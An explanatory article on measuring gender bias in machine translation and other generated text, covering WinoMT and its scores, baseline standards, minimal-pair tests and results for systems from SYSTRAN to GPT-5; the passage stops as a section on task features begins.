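# Gender bias in generated text: do findings from machine translation hold for other tasks?

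## What counts as gender bias in generated text?

Gender bias in generated text is a systematic skew in how a program that generates text represents or treats people of different genders. Examples include a translation program that turns nearly every doctor of unspecified gender into a man, and a chatbot that writes a weaker reference for a woman than for a man with the same record. Systematic measurement began in machine translation, when *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) presented WinoMT, the field's first challenge set for gender bias. A challenge set is a collection of test inputs built to expose one specific weakness of a system.

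Research on other kinds of generated text came later than research on translation. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, lists about two dozen studies of translation and hardly any of stories or summaries. The balance has since begun to shift. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) counts slightly fewer translation papers in 2024 than in 2023, and gives growing interest in what large language models do across many tasks as the most likely reason. Whether findings from translation hold for those tasks depends first on what "bias" means, because researchers use the word for at least three different things.

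### How a model writes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text (strictly, every next token, which may be only part of a word). To write, the program selects one word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The output depends partly on the selection rule. Greedy search always takes the most likely word, beam search extends several candidate sentences and keeps the most probable, and sampling draws at random from the more likely words.

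Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% after "The doctor said that". Sampling from the two produces "he" in about 60% of texts. Greedy search always picks the more probable word, so it produces "he" every time, and the output is more skewed than the model's probabilities.

The tasks differ in how much the model has to invent. Translation, summarisation and image captioning are source-bound, meaning the output must stay faithful to a given text or picture. Stories, advice and replies to users are mostly open-ended, so the model supplies the content. A letter of recommendation falls in between, since the user usually provides a few facts and the model invents the rest.

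### How languages mark gender

How often a model must specify a person's gender depends on the language it writes in. In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) divide languages into three groups by how they express gender.

In Turkish, "O iyi bir arkadaş" can mean either "he is a good friend" or "she is a good friend". Basque also has neutral pronouns and no grammatical gender, though Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, point out that a few words still carry gender, such as *andereño* for a female schoolteacher and *maisu* for a male one. English marks gender mostly in pronouns, so the writer must pick "he" or "she", but "good friend" stays the same. In Italian, a grammatical-gender language, nouns and the words that agree with them carry gender, so a male friend is "un buon amico" and a female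 friend is "una buona amica". German does the same with "ein guter Freund" and "eine gute Freundin".

A translator working from Turkish to English, or from English to Italian, often has to specify a person's gender when the original doesn't. An English summary of an English report can usually leave the gender unspecified by repeating "the doctor".

### Three things called bias

The clearest case is a gender error. WinoMT includes the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". The word "her" is a gender cue, which is anything in the input that specifies the gender of the referent (the person a word or passage is about). It shows that the doctor is a woman, so an Italian translation that uses the masculine "il dottore" contains a gender error.

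A model can show a skewed default when the input gives no cue to a person's gender. The Finnish sentence "Hän on lääkäri" says that someone is a doctor without indicating their gender. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues ran it through DeepL and Google Translate in February 2025 and got "He is a doctor", but the translation of the matching sentence about a nurse used "She". The gender a model gives a referent without a cue is its default gender, and the distribution of those defaults over many outputs is the model's prior.

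Unequal treatment concerns people whose gender is given in the model's input. For example, changing "her" to "his" in the request "Write a reference for the doctor, who is leaving after ten years on her ward" creates a minimal pair, two requests that are identical except for the gender cue. If the woman's letter emphasises her kindness and the man's letter emphasises his clinical judgement, the model has treated them differently without misstating anybody's gender. Unequal treatment can also affect someone other than the person described. Sheng and colleagues distinguish between bias towards people described in a text, people who write it and people it is addressed to. Advice to a user belongs in the last category.

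Only gender errors can be checked sentence by sentence against a right answer, and that answer is only as certain as the cue to the person's gender. Savoldi and colleagues note in their 2025 review that sentences built like WinoMT's allow more than one reading. For example, "her" could conceivably refer to a third woman whom the sentence doesn't otherwise mention. First names are even less reliable cues. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) gives the example of Andrea, a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English and German.

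With a skewed default, no single output is a mistake, so the bias can lie only in the pattern across outputs. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "the actor", which can correctly be translated into French as "l'acteur" or "l'actrice" if nothing in the text indicates gender. In the paper's tests of six translation systems, an average of 293 out of 436 occupations each came out in only one gender, whatever the surrounding text.

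Unequal treatment also needs a comparison, here between the two halves of a pair. Giving both people the same answer is the natural default, but for some requests, such as a question about contraception, identical answers would be worse. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), which reviews 37 papers that introduce fairness tests, treats reference letters as an ambiguous case because the request does not fully settle what a good letter should contain. It ultimately classes them as a normative test, which means the test's designer has to state the value being tested.

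### What to compare a default with

If only the pattern can be biased, someone has to decide what an unbiased pattern looks like. Translation researchers have mostly used two yardsticks, equal shares and workforce statistics, and *Assumed Identities* puts both into one formula. Let $p_g$ be the share of outputs in gender $g$, and $p_g^{\text{ref}}$ the share that the chosen standard calls for. Then

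$$\text{GRAPE}_g = \frac{p_g - p_g^{\text{ref}}}{p_g^{\text{ref}}}$$

A score of 0 means the output matches the standard, and 1 means gender $g$ appears twice as often as it should.

The case for equal shares is that a sentence with no cue gives no reason to favour either gender, and that a system should not carry old inequalities into new text. The case for workforce statistics is that someone who reads about a thousand nurses in translated text should come away with roughly the right idea of the gender balance among nurses. Matching that balance overall does not make individual pronoun choices more accurate. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites US figures in which 46% of doctors are women. On those figures, a system that always wrote "he" for a doctor would be right 54% of the time, while one that chose pronouns at random in proportion to the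 workforce would be right only about half the time.

The two standards can give very different scores. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque labour statistics that Murillo and colleagues used. A system that split its housekeepers evenly between men and women would score 0 on the masculine measure when compared with equal shares, and about 13 when compared with the workforce.

Critics of the workforce standard object that it turns a description into a goal. Van der Linden and colleagues use the statistics as a baseline but explicitly not as an ideal, since output that mirrors an unequal workforce can make the inequality seem natural. The standard also depends on which country's workforce is used. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, translated Hungarian sentences about occupations into English and compared the results with employment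 in both the source and the target country, and with a Hungarian survey of which jobs people perceive as masculine or feminine. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) also compares output with people's own associations, using a survey on 22 roles in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Such surveys are useful for checking whether a model has absorbed a local stereotype, but they are a poor target because a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce the stereotype.

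Neutral wording avoids choosing a gender, either by using "they" ("They are a doctor") or by rephrasing the sentence so that it needs no pronoun. It misgenders nobody and includes people who are neither women nor men. In a grammatical-gender language, though, it can be awkward or impossible, and the systems that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested kept the ambiguity in fewer than 15% of cases. Some people also want feminine forms to be visible. Speakers of Italian or Spanish have long used the masculine as the general form, so "il dottore" may mean a doctor of unstated gender, and a defender of the convention could say that the translation doesn't specify the person's gender. But Savoldi and colleagues' 2025 review cites research suggesting that masculine generics lead people to picture a man as the standard human being. If that is right, a masculine default (a tendency to use masculine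 forms whatever the occupation or context) does harm even where grammar permits it.

In translation, disagreement over which standard to use has seldom changed the overall conclusion, because the output leans so heavily toward the masculine. Google Translate's French output scored 0.92 on the masculine measure when compared with equal shares and 0.89 when compared with French employment data.

Bias is harder to define in open-ended text because the result can depend on the baseline. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women hold 33.0% of such posts and make up 49.8% of residents, so the models over-represented them on either baseline. But a model that made 40% of its chief executives women would over-represent them relative to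 their share of posts and under-represent them relative to their share of residents.

Zheng and colleagues argue that evaluators must justify a standard before using it. For a prompt that asks for a character in a named country, they prefer the gender make-up of that country's population, because the fiction depicts a public whose members all count equally. They would accept the make-up of the workforce for a declared purpose such as simulating a labour market. Giving each gender category an equal share produces almost the same result as population shares when there are only two categories, but a third category would receive a third of the characters however few people belong to it. They therefore think it better to give equal weight to people than to categories. Their argument depends on a premise about whom fiction should represent, and they present their standard as one of several that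 could be defended.

### Harms

Researchers commonly divide the harms of gender bias into two kinds, following Kate Crawford. Representational harm occurs when a group appears too seldom or only in certain roles, for example when every scientist in a set of translated pages is a man. Allocational harm occurs when a group gets less of something, such as jobs, loans or services that work.

Biased wording can put the people it misdescribes at a practical disadvantage. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, had 88 people correct Google Translate output so that references to people were feminine in one version and masculine in another. Each set held 250 sentences, translated from English into Italian, Spanish or German. On average, the feminine version of a set took 2 hours 27 minutes to correct and the masculine version 1 hour 8 minutes; the editors changed 221 sentences in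 the feminine version and 64 in the masculine. Because the system defaults to masculine forms, a woman who wants her biography translated has to spend more time correcting it or pay a translator more to do so.

Gender bias can also harm men. In a decision task in *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), five of six models gave men a lower probability of a favourable answer than women. The study counts this as allocational harm only if an application acts on the answer, which is sensible because a test score alone does not deprive anyone of anything.

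### The limits of two genders

Most of the evidence covers only women and men. Of the 133 translation papers in the 2025 review, 105 treat gender as binary, and Stańczak and Augenstein name this as the first of four faults they found across 304 papers on language technology in general. Part of the reason is practical. Van der Linden and colleagues left out non-binary identities because the labour statistics have no such category. Grammar also makes non-binary people harder to write about in some languages. Spanish needs new endings, as in "Elle es une buene amigue", whereas English already has singular "they".

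*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 models and found that none used neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe") unless the prompt already contained them. A test that counts only "he" and "she" would miss this, and a model that never writes about a non-binary person could get a perfect score.

### Four senses of transfer

The claim that a finding from translation "transfers" to another task can mean four things. The first is that the bias itself carries over, so a model that makes doctors men when it translates also makes them men when it tells a story. The second is that the ranking of models carries over, so a buyer could use translation scores to choose the model that writes the least biased letters. The third is that the test method carries over, so that, for instance, minimal pairs are as informative for advice as for translation. The fourth is that whatever reduces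 bias in translation also reduces it in other tasks.

One of these claims can hold while another fails. The Finnish doctor became "he", whereas three of the four models that van der Linden and colleagues audited made most of their invented American doctors women. The comparison is loose because the systems were different. Still, the same method (giving no gender cue and counting the genders that appear) worked in both settings, even though the direction of the bias reversed. Remedies may be harder to transfer. For simple sentences, Google Translate and DeepL can now show a masculine and a feminine version and let the user choose, but it is hard to imagine doing the same for the heroine of a novel.

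## How is gender bias measured in translation, and what has been found?

Most tests of gender bias in translation are based on WinoMT. It checks for gender errors using English sentences in which a pronoun shows the gender of a person identified only by their job. Later researchers have kept its sentences and changed the scoring, or removed the pronoun to see which gender a system uses by default.

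### WinoMT step by step

Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT, a set of 3,888 sentences, by combining two existing challenge sets, Winogender (720 sentences) and WinoBias (3,168). Both test coreference resolution, which means working out who or what a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions two people by their roles and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. Masculine and feminine pronouns are almost equally common, and 240 sentences have a neutral one.

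The sentences also balance stereotypical pairings of gender and job, such as a female nurse, with counter-stereotypical ones, such as a male receptionist, based on US labour statistics. WinoMT includes two matched subsets for comparing them, described in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025). Each has 1,584 sentences about the same jobs, but one uses the stereotypical pronoun and the other uses the opposite.

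In the sentence "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen", "she" refers to the baker, so the baker is a woman. The test has three steps.

1. The system translates the sentence. Google Translate's Spanish version in 2019 was "Al conserje no le gusta el panadero porque ella siempre desordena la cocina".
2. A word-alignment program matches the English words to the Spanish ones and links "the baker" to "el panadero".
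3. A grammar analyser reads the gender from the article and the word ending. "El panadero" is masculine, and a female baker would be "la panadera", so the translation counts as an error.

The Spanish pronoun "ella" is still feminine, but the janitor is also masculine, so the mess appears to be the fault of a woman who is not mentioned anywhere else in the translation. The procedure needs no human reference translation, so it is cheap to extend to new systems and languages.

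### What the three scores measure

WinoMT's simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of sentences in which the translated job has the right gender. The other two scores are gaps.

The masculine–feminine gap compares how well a system handles men and women. It uses the F1 score, which combines two quantities. For women, precision is the share of the people translated as feminine who really are women, and recall is the share of the women whom the system translated as feminine. Then

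$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \Delta_G = F_1^{\text{masc}} - F_1^{\text{fem}}$$

The stereotype gap, $\Delta_S$, is the system's score on stereotypical sentences minus its score on counter-stereotypical ones. The original paper describes this as a difference in F1 too, but Kappl (2025) points out in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* that the published code uses accuracy.

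Three hypothetical systems show why one score isn't enough. Suppose the test has equal numbers of men and women, half of them in stereotypical jobs.

| Imaginary system | Accuracy | Masculine–feminine gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the pronoun | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Always uses masculine forms | 50% | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |

The second system uses masculine forms for every woman in the test, yet its stereotype gap is zero. A low stereotype gap is therefore a good result only if the masculine–feminine gap is also low.

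The mistranslation of "baker" looks like the second kind of failure. *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Troles and Schmid, 2021) lists women as 60% of US bakers, so a system that followed the stereotype should have written "la panadera".

### Early results

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems and two academic ones on translation into up to eight languages. Accuracy ranged from 28.9% (SYSTRAN into Ukrainian) to 74.1% (Microsoft Translator into German). Google Translate scored 63.6% for French, 53.1% for Spanish and 39.6% for Italian. Some scores are worse than guessing, partly because a translation counts as wrong when the analyser detects no gender in it.

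All the systems did better on stereotypical sentences in every language, by 5.3 to 47.3 points. They also did better on men than on women, except in Microsoft's German output, where the two scores were equal. These figures describe systems from 2019 and are now out of date, but they established that both a masculine default and stereotypes affect translation.

A larger comparison followed a year later. WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, invites research groups and companies to translate the same news texts. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, ran WinoMT on more than 19 of the systems entered that year, translating into Czech, German, Polish and Russian. Every system had a stereotype gap, ranging from 4.3 to 35.1 points.

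The two studies together suggest that the two biases can trade places as systems improve.

| System and output language | Accuracy | Masculine–feminine gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYSTRAN, German (2019) | 48.6% | 34.5 | 10.3 |
| Microsoft Translator, German (2019) | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| zlabs-nlp, Polish (2020) | 46.1% | 50.3 | 4.3 |
| SRPOL, Polish (2020) | 71.2% | 12.0 | 27.6 |

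In each language the more accurate system treats men and women more equally overall but depends more on stereotypes. Kocmi and colleagues found the same tendency across all their systems. Those with a higher BLEU score, a standard quality measure based on overlap with a human translation, tended to have higher gender accuracy (a correlation of 0.66) and a smaller masculine–feminine gap, but a slightly larger stereotype gap. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that good systems may have learned the stereotypes in their training data too well.

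The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a system that hardly ever uses feminine forms has almost no room for a stereotype gap. If it starts using them, but mainly for nurses and housekeepers, it becomes both more accurate and more stereotyped. The most accurate entry, a Czech system trained on whole documents instead of single sentences, reached 83.6% accuracy and still had a stereotype gap of 22.7 points.

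The output language also limits what a system can achieve. Kocmi and colleagues identified 16 jobs and roles, including surgeon, engineer and mechanic, for which a major Polish dictionary gives no feminine form. A translator can still show that the person is a woman by putting "pani" ("Mrs") in front of the masculine noun. The systems got the feminine right in only 1.5% of these cases.

### How reliable are the scores?

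The automatic steps also make mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers read the translations and mark each person's gender, collecting 9,600 judgements. The program's labels matched theirs 87% of the time on average, while the speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time. The program's mistakes often came from quirks of the language. For example, Hebrew normally spells the masculine and feminine words for "baker" the same way, and French shortens both "le" and "la" to "l'" before a vowel.

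With an error rate like that, a difference of two or three points between systems means little, but random misreadings would not produce a stereotype gap of 20 points in language after language. Kocmi and colleagues improved the reading step by adding lists of the usual Czech and Polish translations for each job, which raised agreement with human judges to 96.3% and 98.8% respectively. Their Russian analyser had no such list and failed to find a gender in about 13% of cases, so the low Russian accuracies are partly due to the tool.

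A deeper objection is that a system can choose the wrong gender without being biased, because it may fail to work out whom "she" refers to. *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (2023) points out that a low score under WinoMT's method can reflect bias, but also the difficulty of learning coreference from translations that don't mark it explicitly. The stereotype gap helps distinguish these causes in a way that overall accuracy can't, because a system that was merely bad at pronouns should do equally badly on sentences that match stereotypes and sentences that contradict them.

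Kappl's experiment largely removes the problem by starting from German, where the noun marks gender. "Die Managerin" can only refer to a woman, so the system can get the gender right without resolving any pronoun. Google Translate nevertheless translated it as "el gerente", a male manager. Over 288 such sentences, its accuracy was 66.8% in Spanish and 52.0% in Italian. Weak coreference cannot explain these errors, although unreadable translations account for some of them.

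GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model from OpenAI, did much better. Its accuracy was 95.8% in Spanish, 75.5% in Italian and 55.4% in Russian, its weakest language. Its average masculine–feminine gap was 2.4 points, compared with 11.9 across all six systems. In this test, the model usually preserved a gender already marked on the noun, which is easier than picking it up from a pronoun later in the sentence.

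### The "pretty doctor" and a missing control

Stanovsky and colleagues also tested whether a stereotyped adjective could offset a job's gender stereotype. They put "pretty" before every woman's job and "handsome" before every man's. Google Translate now correctly translated the baker in their example as a woman, writing "la panadera bonita" for "the pretty baker". Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. The natural explanation was that "pretty" had made a feminine translation more likely, offsetting the job's stereotype.

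Troles and Schmid tested that explanation with WiBeMT, a challenge set of 70,686 English sentences. They chose ten adjectives that are close to feminine words in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how words are used), such as "perky" and "brunette", and ten that are close to masculine words, such as "grizzled" and "eminent". They added each adjective to all 3,168 WinoBias sentences, regardless of the person's gender. A further 4,158 sentences combined 99 jobs with 42 verbs, such as "dances" and "boasts", and had no pronoun.

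In July 2020 they translated the whole set into German with DeepL, Microsoft Translator and Google Translate. They sorted the German translations of each job into lists by hand to avoid the errors of an automatic analyser. A check of more than 2,600 classified sentences found no mistakes.

Since half the people in the WinoBias sentences are women, a perfect system would use a feminine form about half the time. The table gives the actual shares.

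| Adjective before the job | DeepL | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 35.8% | 33.2% |
| Feminine | 49.5% | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Masculine | 44.6% | 39.3% | 37.9% |

The masculine adjectives raised the feminine share in all three systems, although Troles and Schmid had expected them to reduce it. (One passage in their results mistakenly calls the adjectives in the last row feminine.) According to the paper's counts, the share of women translated correctly rose by 11 to 13 percentage points with a feminine adjective and by 6 to 10 points with a masculine one.

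This considerably weakens the "pretty doctor" result. The 2019 experiment added "pretty" only for women, so it couldn't show whether accuracy rose because the word is feminine or because any adjective would have helped. Troles and Schmid think accuracy would very likely still have risen if either "pretty" or "handsome" had been added to every sentence. This is probable but not proven, because their evidence comes from German and the earlier gains were in Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian.

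Stereotyped adjectives still seem to matter, because feminine ones raised the feminine share by 2.2 to 4.9 points more than masculine ones did. It remains unexplained why a masculine adjective like "grizzled" would raise that share at all. The DeepL figures are the most trustworthy because the shares leave out translations that the researchers could not classify or judged wrong, and after masculine adjectives these made up only 3% of DeepL's output, compared with 14% of Google's and 19% of Microsoft's.

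The sentences without a pronoun show which gender the systems use by default. Only 5% to 12% of the translations used feminine forms, depending on the system and on whether the verb was stereotypically masculine or feminine. Stereotypically feminine verbs raised the share significantly in DeepL and Microsoft Translator but not in Google Translate.

The job affected the gender used in the translation much more than the verb did. For the third of jobs most associated with women, feminine forms made up 25.1% of DeepL's translations, 19.0% of Microsoft's and 17.6% of Google's. For all other jobs, the share was below 2%. Farkas and Németh had also found, in Google's translations from Hungarian into English, that the job affected the pronoun more than an added adjective did.

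### Does the system use the pronoun?

Accuracy includes translations that are right by luck. A system that always makes housekeepers feminine will be right whenever the housekeeper is "she", even if it ignores the pronoun. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* uses a stricter score, minimal pair accuracy, to deal with this. One pair is "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The system gets credit only if it writes "la bibliotecaria" in the first case and "il bibliotecario" in the second.

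A system that always used the masculine, or always followed the stereotype, would score 50% on ordinary accuracy and 0% on minimal pairs. A system that picked one of the two genders at random for each sentence would score 25% on minimal pairs.

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, combined this score with a direct measure of the model's default gender, or prior. They rewrote WinoMT with neutral pronouns, as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". An Italian translation normally still makes the developer masculine or feminine, so the share of masculine forms across all such sentences shows the prior.

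They applied both measures to three related models translating from English into Italian. Llama2 is a general-purpose language model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama2 after further training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on examples of translation requests and good answers. All three have 7 billion parameters, so the differences between them come from training.

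| | Llama2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all sentences | 48.9% | 47.4% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy, women | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Minimal pair accuracy | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Masculine share without a cue | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

Llama2's ordinary accuracy of 48.9% looks like guesswork, but its minimal pair accuracy is only about half of what coin tosses would produce. The model is mostly giving the same job the same gender whatever the pronoun. The published figures allow a rough check. If $A_{\text{pro}}$ and $A_{\text{anti}}$ are the accuracies on the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical subsets, and $\text{MPA}$ is minimal pair accuracy, then the share of pairs with exactly one correct sentence is

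$$A_{\text{pro}} + A_{\text{anti}} - 2 \times \text{MPA}$$

For Llama2 this is 64.8 + 40.1 − 26.2, or about 79% of pairs. For TowerInstruct it is about 52%.

Extra training on translations barely changed the scores, but instruction tuning changed them a lot. TowerInstruct's accuracy on women more than doubled, though its accuracy on men fell by about eight points compared with Llama2. Minimal pair accuracy nearly tripled, which shows that TowerInstruct responds more to the pronoun. If it had only shifted its default towards the feminine, it would have exchanged errors about women for errors about men, and minimal pair accuracy would have stayed low.

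TowerInstruct's correct pairs also cover a wider range of jobs, split almost evenly between those stereotyped as women's and those stereotyped as men's. About 73% of the pairs Llama2 got right involved jobs stereotyped as women's. That makes sense for a model with a strong masculine default, since it can produce masculine versions of almost any job but feminine versions of only a few. Neither Llama2 nor TowerBase ever produced "la meccanica" for a female mechanic.

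Manna and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word when it produces the next one. In one of the most responsive parts of the network, the weight on a feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came between Llama2 and TowerBase, even though translations did not improve at that stage. They suggest that TowerBase had already learned to pick up the cue and that instruction tuning taught the model to use it. The evidence is only a correlation, and they did not test the explanation by changing the attention weights.

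Newer designs were no better than older ones at this. mBART, an earlier translation model with separate parts for reading the source and writing the output, scored 60.9% on accuracy and 38.5% on minimal pairs, slightly above TowerInstruct on both. Two other models of that type, NLLB-200 and OPUS-MT, scored 30.2% and 6.1% on minimal pairs.

The study covers one language pair and fairly small models. The analyser failed to find a gender in 9% to 13% of the ordinary WinoMT translations. These translations count as errors, so the true accuracies may be somewhat higher, but Manna and colleagues report that their conclusions would hold even if all of them were correct.

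### From constructed sentences to natural ones

WinoMT's sentences follow a few templates, and people rarely write like that. Stanovsky and colleagues themselves called for a larger collection with natural examples, and *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (2021) introduced one, the BUG corpus.

*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) tested TowerInstruct and mBART on natural English sentences. A linguist marked the gender of every person in the English text and in both Italian translations. Many of these people appeared only as "I" or "you". English doesn't show their gender, but Italian often does in an adjective, so "I am happy" is "sono contento" for a man and "sono contenta" for a woman.

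When the English gave no gender cue and the Italian translation marked gender, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times (86% masculine), and mBART used the masculine 88% of the time. On the neutral version of WinoMT, TowerInstruct's masculine share was 75.2%, so WinoMT's constructed sentences may understate its masculine default. A plausible reason is that WinoMT contains many jobs stereotyped as female, such as nurse and housekeeper, which make feminine translations more likely, while "I" and "you" carry no such stereotype.

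Outright errors were much rarer in the natural text. Where the English marked someone as a woman and the Italian showed a gender, TowerInstruct was right 104 times and wrong 8 times, and mBART was right 88 times and wrong 25. On WinoMT, TowerInstruct got 52% of the women right. The two methods count unreadable cases differently, but the contrast is still large. A challenge set concentrates on difficult sentences, so its error rate is a poor guide to how often readers of ordinary translations will see a mistake.

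### Sentences with several right answers

*GATE* (2023), by Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, tests whether a system can offer every valid translation when the gender is open. It contains a varied collection of ambiguous English sentences, each with alternative translations into French, Spanish and Italian. Researchers later added neutral Italian versions, which *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024) uses to test gender-fair writing.

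Whether a sentence belongs in GATE depends on the output language. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) gives the example "I am going to the market". The Spanish translation is the same for a man and a woman, so the speaker would not count as ambiguous in GATE for Spanish. The Hindi translation changes with the speaker's gender, so the speaker would count as ambiguous for Hindi.

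*GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024) extends this work to the opposite direction, from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian into English. It contains between 1,250 and 1,850 natural sentences per language, with feminine, masculine and neutral English versions. One Turkish sentence could mean "He asked his sister if she would visit", but *kardeş* can mean either brother or sister, and the person asking could be of any gender. Each of the two people can be translated as feminine, masculine or neutral, so there are nine valid translations. Other sentences mix people of known and unknown gender. If the Turkish had *kız kardeş*, which means "sister", only three translations would be valid.

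The researchers gave GPT-4 a translation and asked it to write all-feminine, all-masculine and all-neutral versions. When the original translation used a single gender and only pronouns had to change, GPT-4's version exactly matched the human one in 96% to 99% of cases. When nouns such as "sister" were involved, the match rate generally fell to between 50% and 80%, partly because the model had to identify the words whose gender the source had already fixed. Some mismatches were acceptable alternative wordings, so the lower scores exaggerate the difficulty.

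### Translating out of genderless languages

*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) contains 3,950 items in six languages that have no separate words for "he" and "she": Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. This makes the languages well suited to showing which gender a system defaults to. Each item mentions two people, usually a woman and a man, and then uses a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. For example, the Turkish "Sally ve Adam rakip. O daha hızlı koşuyor" means that Sally and Adam are rivals and one of them runs faster. Google Translate, GPT-4 and two other systems all translated the second sentence as "He runs faster".

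In 1,593 of the items a stereotype could influence the choice. The table shows which pronouns the systems used in these.

| System | He | She | They | One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 75.3% | 19.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 60.2% | 22.3% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| NLLB-200 (1.3 billion parameters) | 67.5% | 27.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| NLLB-200 (600 million parameters) | 47.2% | 46.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

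The smaller version of NLLB-200, Meta's open translation model, used "he" and "she" almost equally, while the larger one strongly favoured "he". The preference also varied by topic. For sentences about leadership, Google Translate used "he" 5.9 times as often as "she", and GPT-4 used it 4.3 times as often. For traits associated with women, the ratios fell to 2.8 and 1.5, so the stereotype weakened the preference for "he" but did not reverse it.

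Because both people are in the sentence, a wrong guess changes who did what. Writing "he" credits Adam with the faster run. The pronoun shares are therefore also hard to compare with results from WinoMT's neutral sentences, where the model assigns a gender to a single person whose gender is unknown.

Zahraei and Emami treat "One runs faster" as the correct answer for an open case. They avoided "they" because readers could take it to mean both people, which is a fair concern after a sentence about two rivals. But few translators would use "one" this way, so the choice lowers the systems' accuracy scores. On their test portion, GPT-4 chose a neutral pronoun in only 2.5% of these cases, a figure that appears to leave out "they". A model they fine-tuned on similar items reached 93.37%.

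In another 1,567 items, the context implies the right pronoun. For example, if Isabella loves sport and Ali loves music, Isabella is presumably the one who wants to be a professional athlete. GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89.3% of these items and Google Translate in 55.5%. Google used "he" in 85% of them, although the right answers were split almost evenly. GPT-4 therefore mostly chose "he" in items without such context even though it could use context well. The GPT-4 version tested dates from June 2023.

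### Basque and the newest models tested

Murillo and colleagues tested the most recent models in any of these studies with their Basque benchmarks, published in March 2026. They translated WinoMT into Basque, whose neutral pronouns remove the cue to gender. After removing duplicates and adapting details such as currencies, they had 1,827 sentences. They then had 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, translate these into Spanish, and most of them into French as well.

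Every system favoured masculine forms in both languages. Even for housekeepers, nearly all of whom are women in the Basque labour statistics, the average masculine score in Spanish was 23.4 on the GRAPE formula. That corresponds to masculine forms in about 85% of translations. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently made feminine.

The systems differed more in how closely their output followed the workforce. Murillo and colleagues calculated the correlation between the share of feminine forms for each job and the share of women who do it. In Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, at 0.49, compared with 0.26 for DeepSeek and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. A high correlation means that a system tends to use feminine forms more often for jobs that more women do. A low one can mean that it uses the masculine for nearly everybody, and Claude Sonnet 4 was among the systems that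 deviated most from the statistics on housekeepers. GPT-5 is closer to reality on this measure, but someone who objects to stereotypes could reasonably call it the more stereotyped model.

The settings may explain part of the difference. Murillo and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 at temperature 0, which is effectively greedy search and can exaggerate a skewed default. They ran DeepSeek with its usual settings and GPT-5 with as little reasoning as possible.

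A second Basque benchmark tests for unequal treatment instead of default genders. The researchers wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences about people, and compared how well the systems translated each version into Basque. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. Batua, a commercial Basque service, was the only system that did significantly better on the masculine Spanish sentences by both quality measures. Translations from English showed no general pattern favouring either gender.

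GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp all date from 2025, and none of these tests covers the newer models their developers have since released. The WinoMT-style results for those three measure only default gender, not how often the models would overlook a "she" in an English sentence. Minimal pairs measure that, but the figures for large language models come from Llama2 and its two Tower descendants, which are older and far smaller.

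## Which features of a task change how the bias appears?

Sheng and colleagues divide text generation tasks into two classes. In a continuation task, such as dialogue or story-writing, the model continues from a prompt. In a transformation task, such as translation, paraphrasing or summarisation, the model turns an existing text into another form. These classes correspond roughly to open-ended and source-bound tasks.

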